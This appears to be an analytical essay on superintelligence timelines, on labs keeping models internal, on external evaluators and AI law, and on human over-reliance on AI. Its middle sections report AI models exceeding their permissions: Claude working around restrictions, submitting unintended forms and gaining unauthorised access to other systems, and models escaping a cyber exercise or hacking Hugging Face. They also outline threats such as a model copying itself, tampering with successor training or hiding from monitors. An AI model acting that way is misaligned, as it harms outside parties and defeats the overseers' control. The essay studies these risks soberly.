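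Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how one parameter can spoil a careful calculation. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when labs could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. She estimated the compute required from several comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, weighted them, and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, algorithms and spending. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest, and that models might not need such long training tasks.

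Cotra's 2020 calculation assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Even the faster rate gives only an eightfold gain from 2020 to 2026, while the 3.5-fold yearly gain that Whitfill and colleagues estimate would give about 1,800-fold. Her view has since changed much further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

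### Can past underestimates tell us about future limits?

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts based on someone's sense of what AI can't do. They are much weaker evidence about a shortage that hasn't begun, because the forecasts covered a period when compute was growing several-fold a year and can't show how AI would progress without that growth.

For example, someone in early 2025 might have thought it equally likely that compute was already running into limits, that it would do so around 2030, or that it would not do so before superintelligence. Suppose the rapid progress that followed had a 10% chance of happening if compute was already running into limits, and a 60% chance otherwise. The probability that limits had already arrived would then fall from 33% to 8%. The other two possibilities would rise to 46% each and remain equally likely, because both were compatible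 with rapid progress up to 2026.

The misses also aren't independent. Todd says he was wrong mainly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he expected it to fall partly back to the old trend. Many other forecasters probably made the same mistake, so five bad forecasts may reflect little more than one shared error. Todd and most other forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

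Revenue is a better guide to future limits than test scores are, because it pays for the next round of chips. Revenue above forecast weakens the case that money will run short, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a power line.

Even a severe limit on compute growth causes less delay if it comes later. If growth stays fast for three years and then slows sharply, a lab reaches Q = 10,000 in 2032. If the slowdown began now, it would get there in 2046. Even Q = 1 million would be reached in 2042 if the slowdown came three years from now. So a sceptic who accepts that compute will keep growing quickly until 2030 has to assume that Q is about a million, or that an idea is missing, to put superintelligence in the 2040s.

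## Judge whether staying inside the lab would limit its effect

A forecast date for superintelligence is the date when one lab has it, and nobody else may be able to use it for some time afterwards. The system might stay inside the lab because it is too expensive to run widely or because somebody chooses to keep it there. These reasons need separate tests, since running costs tend to fall without anyone deciding anything, while a choice lasts until somebody changes it. Even if the system stays inside for years, that supports the sceptic's case only if it has little effect from there.

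### The cost of running it

Once a lab has paid for the $280 billion run in the cost example, it gains from every customer who pays more than the running cost. The same run gives a rough estimate of that cost:

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP produces a model with about 41 trillion parameters.
2. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so each token takes about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP.
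3. Inference usually makes poorer use of chips than training does. At 10% utilisation, an H100 delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 1.2 tokens per second.
4. A copy that works at 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 41 chips. At $2 an hour each, it costs $82 an hour.

The 58 million chips that trained the model could run about 1.4 million such copies at once. Each would cost about $455 per million tokens. OpenAI's newest model cost only $10 per million output tokens in December 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). But many firms already pay people more than $82 an hour, and would pay that much for work that no person could do.

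Running costs also rise more slowly than training costs. The run at Q = 10,000 uses 25 times as much compute as the example, but by the same rule its model has only five times as many parameters, so running a copy would cost about $410 an hour. Many current designs use only some of their parameters for each token, which would lower both figures.

Cost could still keep a system inside the lab if it has to run for a very long time to solve a problem. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked a combined 880,000 hours. At $82 an hour, that would cost $72 million, and few customers would pay so much for one answer.

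They might not have to wait long for a lower price. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It later released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), and described it as similar to o3-mini on common benchmarks. By December 2026 gpt-oss-20b cost $0.13, which is 34 times less, a fall of nearly sevenfold a year. This is only one comparison, and part of the fall may come from competition between companies that host the free model without having paid to train it. Even if prices fell only fivefold a year, the $72 million answer would cost about $580,000 after three years.

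This trend is in the price of a given level of ability, which is different from the price of the best model available. Labs often spend their savings on a more capable system, so the newest model can stay expensive while last year's abilities become cheap. Even if the newest system always costs too much for most people, any given level of ability can still become affordable to them later.

A high price can also result from a lab's choice to keep copies for its own research. If a copy is worth $500 an hour to that research, the lab won't rent it out for $100. Customers would think the system was too expensive for anyone to use, even while the lab was using every copy.

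### What labs already keep back

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei counts the delay in general release among the safety decisions that hurt the company commercially.

The limits have since narrowed. Anthropic now sells general-release models such as Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against cyberattacks, while some outside testers have used Claude Mythos 5 with those safeguards switched off. OpenAI similarly planned a broad release of Astra but at first restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A lab loses much less revenue by holding back one dangerous ability than by holding back a whole model,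 so it can probably keep up the narrower limit for longer.

Labs can also withhold what their models find. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that affected no system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

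The labs treated a later set of findings very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact timelines. They also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

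These findings had effects outside the labs almost at once. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued a warning based on them. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice called the findings "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Both labs brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. These effects came from models that no customer could use and results that hardly anyone outside the labs had seen.

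### Actions from inside

A confined system can also speed up AI research in its own lab, and so lead to an even stronger system sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of how such harm could begin. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with its successor's training. Employees give internal models access to code, computers and unreleased research, which customers never see.

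The incidents known so far are much less serious, but they show that a model can affect the outside world before its maker sells it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Anthropic's Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. In most, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and in some it submitted a form it should not have. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, told the White House and the agencies concerned, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

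Anthropic considered four earlier incidents more severe. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dates from January 2026, until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

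Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. At that rate, 1.4 million copies each doing one task a day would cause about 30 incidents a day. The rate for ordinary work is probably far lower, because these tests asked Claude to attack computer systems and ran without the usual safeguards. But a rare failure can still happen every day when a lab runs enough copies, even if the lab has no customers.

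Other tests had worse results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Apollo Research points out that testing the finished model before release could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

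Labs can fix some of this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor Anthropic has built that blocks attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly, ends the task and alerts a person. But a system with no internet access could still act through the people who use its results, such as engineers who run its code and managers who follow its advice. A superintelligence might also be able to hide what it was doing from its monitors.

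### Outside checks on internal use

Customers can't see how a lab uses its own models, so outsiders have to rely on the lab or on evaluators it lets in. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's first industry-wide pilot of such an evaluation, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. The reviewers' main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version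 suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

This matters more for a superintelligence than for the models under review. If the main protection is a model's lack of ability, that protection disappears as the model improves. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions.

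A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more evidence. It also found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Labs have since let some evaluators work on site:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
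|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, for four months | Restrictions on talking to staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks, and only the alignment tests |

Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

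The public then has to trust those conclusions without seeing all the reasons. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted parts of the assessment of its AI research to protect information that could speed up other developers. As a lab worries more about its methods spreading, it becomes harder for outsiders to check how the lab uses them.

OpenAI's programme is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The fourth is Goodfire, which, like METR, is also one of its assessors. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has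 not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. As a safeguard, Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce also sets out the conditions for its staff in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Readers can then at least tell whether the evaluators looked and found nothing or were unable to look.

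### What the law requires

Most AI law applies when a company sells a model or makes it available. The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A superintelligence that a lab never offered in Europe could therefore fall mostly outside the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But they don't need permission to use a model internally, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

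The law's definition of a frontier model also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training. Anthropic's chief architect put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that level. If his figure includes later training, those models fall outside the definition even though some advanced the frontier. A superintelligence trained with much better methods could also fall outside it.

Companies' own rules fill only part of the gap. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for adopting a compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use, and for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Anyone who expects confinement to keep a superintelligence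 safe is therefore relying heavily on promises the lab can revise.

### How long one lab's restraint lasts

A lab that keeps its own system inside can't stop another lab from building one. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. If that gap were eight months and a lab kept a model inside for three years, anyone could download something similar for the last 28 months of that period. By the estimate for the example run, 41 H100s would be enough to run a copy.

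The gap could widen if the leading lab used its system for research. If that doubled the lab's pace, a rival eight months behind would lack progress that used to take 16 months. The gap could also shrink once the lab announced a success, because competitors would know that the goal was possible and roughly where to look.

Rivals can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that, according to one US official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed.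 Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, keeping a model inside the lab could work better than the current gap suggests. Distillation needs the stronger model's answers, so outsiders can't distill a model that never answers them, unless somebody steals it. If distillation explains only a small part of rivals' progress, they will catch up at much the same speed whether the lab sells its model or not.

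The labs don't expect restraint to last. In their joint statement on cryptography, they stress that American labs are not the only research labs. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Companies that sell cyber defence have an interest in that message, but the AI labs also have an interest in appearing able to control their technology.

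### What confinement is good for

Even a few months' delay can help if people use the time. By keeping the cryptographic weaknesses secret, the labs gave themselves and others time to change their encryption before attackers worked out the same mathematics. Some of the damage may be irreparable, because anyone who has already recorded encrypted messages could read them later. But without the delay, attackers would have started at the same time as defenders, who usually have more to organise.

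Keeping a system inside the lab also greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse it. Suppose one person in a million would use a superintelligence to try to cause a catastrophe. A model with 500 million users would have about 500 such people, while a lab with 5,000 staff would probably have none. But the few people with access would hold far more power, and fewer outsiders could notice if they abused it.

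These are good reasons for a lab to delay a release, but they give much less support to the claim that a confined superintelligence would hardly matter. To make it nearly harmless, the lab would have to cut it off from the internet, keep it out of AI research and leave its discoveries unused, and no investor would put up $280 billion for a system restricted in that way.

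## Judge whether trust and dependence bring the danger forward

A sceptic could be right about cost, supply, demand and confinement and still be wrong to feel safe. According to the counter-view, AI well short of superintelligence can do great harm once people depend on it. The argument has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI proves useful, so people use it more.
2. They let it make decisions instead of only suggesting them.
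3. Because it is usually right, they check it less.
4. Their own skills fade, and the staff and procedures that could replace the AI disappear.
5. Taking the decisions back becomes very costly, even after something has gone wrong.

Suppose an office decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its caseworkers get 3% of them wrong. It starts by giving 10,000 claims to an AI that gets 5% wrong. Caseworkers catch 80% of the AI's errors, so 100 get through. A few years later, a better AI handles 90,000 claims and gets 1% wrong, but the caseworkers have stopped looking closely and catch only 20% of its errors, so 720 get through.

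That is seven times as many AI errors, but the office makes fewer mistakes overall than before (about 1,000 a year instead of 2,800), so its managers have no obvious reason to stop. Caseworkers mostly make unrelated mistakes, but an unusual failure, such as a faulty update, could make the AI misjudge the same kind of claim everywhere at once. If the update affected a fifth of the AI's claims, 1,200 errors a month would get through at the same catch rate. The office could switch the AI off, but if it had kept only enough caseworkers for the other 10,000 claims, most people would then get no decision.

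None of this requires superintelligence. The AI has to be good enough to get the job, but it doesn't have to outwit anyone or want anything. A failure at one office is much less than a catastrophe, though, which would require many institutions to fail together or be unable to recover.

Dependence could also bring superintelligence closer. An office with hardly any caseworkers left has to keep paying for AI even if the price goes up, and this reliable income makes it easier for a lab to borrow. In the delay calculation, superintelligence would arrive 0.6 to 3.5 years sooner if compute grew fourfold a year rather than twofold. Income from dependent customers could bring it forward by that much only if it accounted for the whole difference in growth.

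### How much people have handed over

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million in October 2025, up from 100 million in 2023. The first step has therefore happened on a huge scale, but these numbers measure dependence poorly, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who can't do their job without AI.

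Falling prices will probably increase AI use further. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked an AI for help more often when each request cost them less.

There is less evidence about how many decisions people have handed over. One of the clearest cases is the AI lab Anthropic, which said that Claude was writing more than 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers may still choose what to build and review the result, so the figure measures how much work they have handed over more than how many decisions.

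### Whether people check the answers

Over-reliance is hard to study because following good advice is sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer.

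In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In another, 28% of answers were correct without AI and 10% with it, but average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

Money helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for less advice and gave more correct answers. People with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2% when they were reminded of the stakes before every question, still far below the 41% among people without it. With such small stakes and questions on subjects where nobody is an expert, such as the uniforms in a film, this is a weak test of how a surgeon or an engineer would behave. The experiments are good evidence that a fluent answer can stop people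 from noticing that they don't know something, but they can't show how often this causes harm at work.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call the uncritical acceptance of AI's answers "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes confidently wrong. As Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports, people who consulted it scored 25 percentage points higher than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. These figures imply a break-even point for an AI that is right with probability *p*:

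average gain = 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15

The gain is positive whenever the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time, and at 95% accuracy it is 23 points. Most users therefore do better by deferring to a good AI than by ignoring it. But the habit of deferring makes it hard for them to catch the 5% of answers that are wrong.

Rewards and feedback can help people reject wrong advice. In a third experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of them a 20-cent bonus and told them at once whether each answer was right. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They still accepted most of it, and few workplaces can provide instant feedback. An office that refuses a valid claim, for example, may not find out for months.

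Evidence from real work points the same way but is weaker. *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey of 319 workers, who gave more than 900 examples of using AI. Those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking. However, people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought.

Checking gets harder as AI takes on longer jobs. Franzen reports that Anthropic wants Claude to work on assignments lasting weeks, with millions of copies running at once. Anthropic's warning to investors that human reviewers may not keep up matters most for work like that. If a million agents each made 100 decisions a day, and each decision took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about a million full-time reviewers. Checking a 1% sample would take about 10,000 reviewers and would find common errors but miss most rare ones.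 AI reviewers could check far more, though they may miss the same errors as the system they are checking.

### Whether skills fade

Short experiments find that people do worse when they lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some of them use an AI assistant, then took it away for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded weak participants in a way that removed more of them from the group without AI.

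They fixed this in a second experiment, and the gap narrowed, with solve rates of 71% against 77%. The loss was mostly among people who had asked the AI for direct answers, who solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so some of that difference may reflect motivation. People could lose some practice in the sessions, which lasted only about 15 minutes, but that is far too little time to lose a profession's skills.

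Longer studies suggest that the design of the tool matters a lot. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised their scores in maths practice by 48%, but they later did 17% worse in an exam than students who had never used AI. A guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found something similar in a trial with 52 developers. Those who used AI understood less afterwards, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing it the work.

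Some apparent skill loss is a failure to learn. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data-science tasks outside their expertise. ChatGPT improved their results, but the researchers found no evidence that the consultants were better at technical questions afterwards without it. The consultants had lost no skills, but if their firm mistook them for data scientists and stopped hiring real ones, it would depend on the tool.

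The most discussed evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights growths that could become cancer. A Polish study compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, detection of adenomas, a common type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly.

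A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI hadn't improved their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. Both studies included too few doctors to settle whether years of use would erode expert skill.

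Relying on AI may also lead people to rely on it more. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes two software engineering students who got stuck on AI-written work and turned to AI for more help. This worked for one of them, who still couldn't have found the mistake alone. The other watched the AI change many things at once and couldn't tell whether it was on the right track. Two students are only an illustration, but they show how the fourth step can lead to the fifth without anyone deciding to give up control.

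### How far a trusted AI can persuade

If people rely on AI for advice, it could also influence those who are supposed to supervise it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change the opinions of 6,923 participants in almost 19,000 text conversations. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, have since extended the June 2026 study.

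AI moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

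The advantage came mainly from the amount of information the AI could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the debaters they had coached. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims, so people who judge an AI's arguments by how convincing they sound may miss many of its errors.

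But most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. All of them had also agreed to have a conversation about politics, which most chatbot users rarely do.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. Others used a normal chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

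Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point result could be chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. One reason the covert persuasion had so little effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. This rose to 60% by the end, after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The lack of mentions explains only part of the difference, because even if the entire effect on the broader measure came from that 60%, the effect on them would be about a sixth as large as that of the open conversation.

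This should ease the fear that a familiar chatbot could secretly steer a whole population. It is less reassuring about officials and managers who ask AI for advice on a decision they are making, because they start the open conversation themselves.

### From dependence to disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how dependence could end in catastrophe. It starts from two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people today. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and these systems need people to function. A government that depends on workers' taxes has to keep workers educated, healthy and reasonably cooperative, but it would have much less reason to if it depended instead on taxes from AI companies' profits.

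On their account, competition drives the change. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so skills begin to disappear before AI can do the work. Companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence politics, which makes it harder for governments to slow the process. Eventually people can no longer control enough resources to protect themselves, and the authors think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, even without an AI planning a takeover or a sudden leap in ability.

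The full argument requires AI that can outcompete people in almost every role, which is close to the definition of AGI, though it doesn't require superintelligence or a sudden takeover. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can therefore reasonably think the final stages are too. Only the early stages, such as weaker oversight and fewer trained people, are possible with today's systems.

Critics also dispute that all humans would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people lose their wages, the income from AI will go to the owners of capital, who will still be human, so a few people are more likely to become extremely powerful than everyone is to lose power. The essay considers the disempowerment of everyone by AI that does what its makers intend about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The objection is strong,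 but if power is concentrated this way, the many people who own almost nothing would still lose it.

The essay also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce each other, so the institutions people would use to respond may already be weaker. Which side is right depends mostly on the fifth step. Gradual change is much safer than sudden change if institutions can still run without AI when the trouble becomes obvious. Otherwise, early warnings may be of little use.

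In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit the reactions that would counteract it. New technologies usually provoke conflict, and people organise against changes they dislike. Local bans on data centres are a current example, although they have delayed little construction so far. A backlash makes a smooth slide into dependence less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects that social conflict over AI could itself be highly disruptive.

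Some people don't think a loss of human control would necessarily be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. But the aristocracy lost power to other humans, who could be reasoned with and voted out. The case for a handover also depends on knowing that the AI is well aligned, which is hard to know once people can no longer check its work.

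### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue about this in public. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

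Executives at other AI companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Both men's companies compete with Anthropic and sell systems that people hand work over to, so their statements are weak evidence of what their own customers will delegate.

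*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In Axios's follow-up, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

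None of these leaders publicly supports letting AI rule. The harder problem is that AI can move gradually from doing jobs to governing. If AI decided nearly all benefit claims and nobody could check its decisions, it would control a large part of how a government treats its citizens, even though deciding any one claim is just a job. A society could reach that point through thousands of sensible purchases, without ever voting to hand over power.

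### What holds dependence back

Organisations have good reasons to keep checks on AI where mistakes are expensive. A hospital that harms a patient can face a lawsuit, and Anthropic itself warns that contractual limits on liability may not hold up when an AI agent is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow also applies, because institutions that take years to adopt AI have years to learn where it fails.

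Liability works best when the harm is visible and somebody can trace it to a decision. It does much less about a slow loss of skill, which has no single victim and may not show up until the AI fails. Liability could even encourage dependence on AI, because once most hospitals follow an AI's advice, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong may be harder to defend than one who followed it.

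Distrust is also common. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that in a survey of US health-care workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. This should help, since Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI less were less likely to follow its wrong advice. But a worried doctor with 15 minutes per patient may still accept the AI's suggestion, so distrust protects patients only if the hospital also gives its staff time to check.

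A rule that a human must approve every decision can also be weaker than it looks. Someone who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The human is still formally in charge but barely has time to read the file on a difficult case.

### How to tell whether checking is keeping up

User numbers and revenue can't show whether an organisation is able to catch AI's mistakes or do without it. These tests come closer:

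| Question | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do people catch errors? | Slip known errors into the AI's work and count how many staff find | The share falls as use grows |
| Can they review enough? | Divide the decisions staff can check properly by the decisions AI makes | AI's decisions grow faster than reviewing capacity |
| Do they still have the skills? | Have staff do some of the work without AI every few months | They do worse than before the AI arrived |
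| Can they go back? | Switch the AI off for a day and see how much of the work gets done | Less gets done each year |
| Is there another supplier? | Move some critical work to a different system | The move fails or takes months |

The second test gives a simple measure of coverage:

coverage = decisions people can check properly ÷ decisions AI makes

Suppose a bank can check half of its AI's decisions this year. If the number of decisions triples every year while the bank's capacity to check them grows by 20% a year, the share it can check falls to 20% after one year and 8% after two. That drop could be harmless if the AI sorts emails and dangerous if it approves large payments, so the bank should calculate the share separately for the decisions where an error would do the most harm.

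Falling coverage can also be reasonable if the AI is becoming more reliable. The number of uncaught errors takes this into account. It equals the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that nobody catches. In the benefits office, uncaught errors rose from 100 to 720 even though the AI had become five times as accurate. The office should then compare this number with the errors its staff would have made on the same claims, and ask how bad a single failure could be if it affected all the claims at once.

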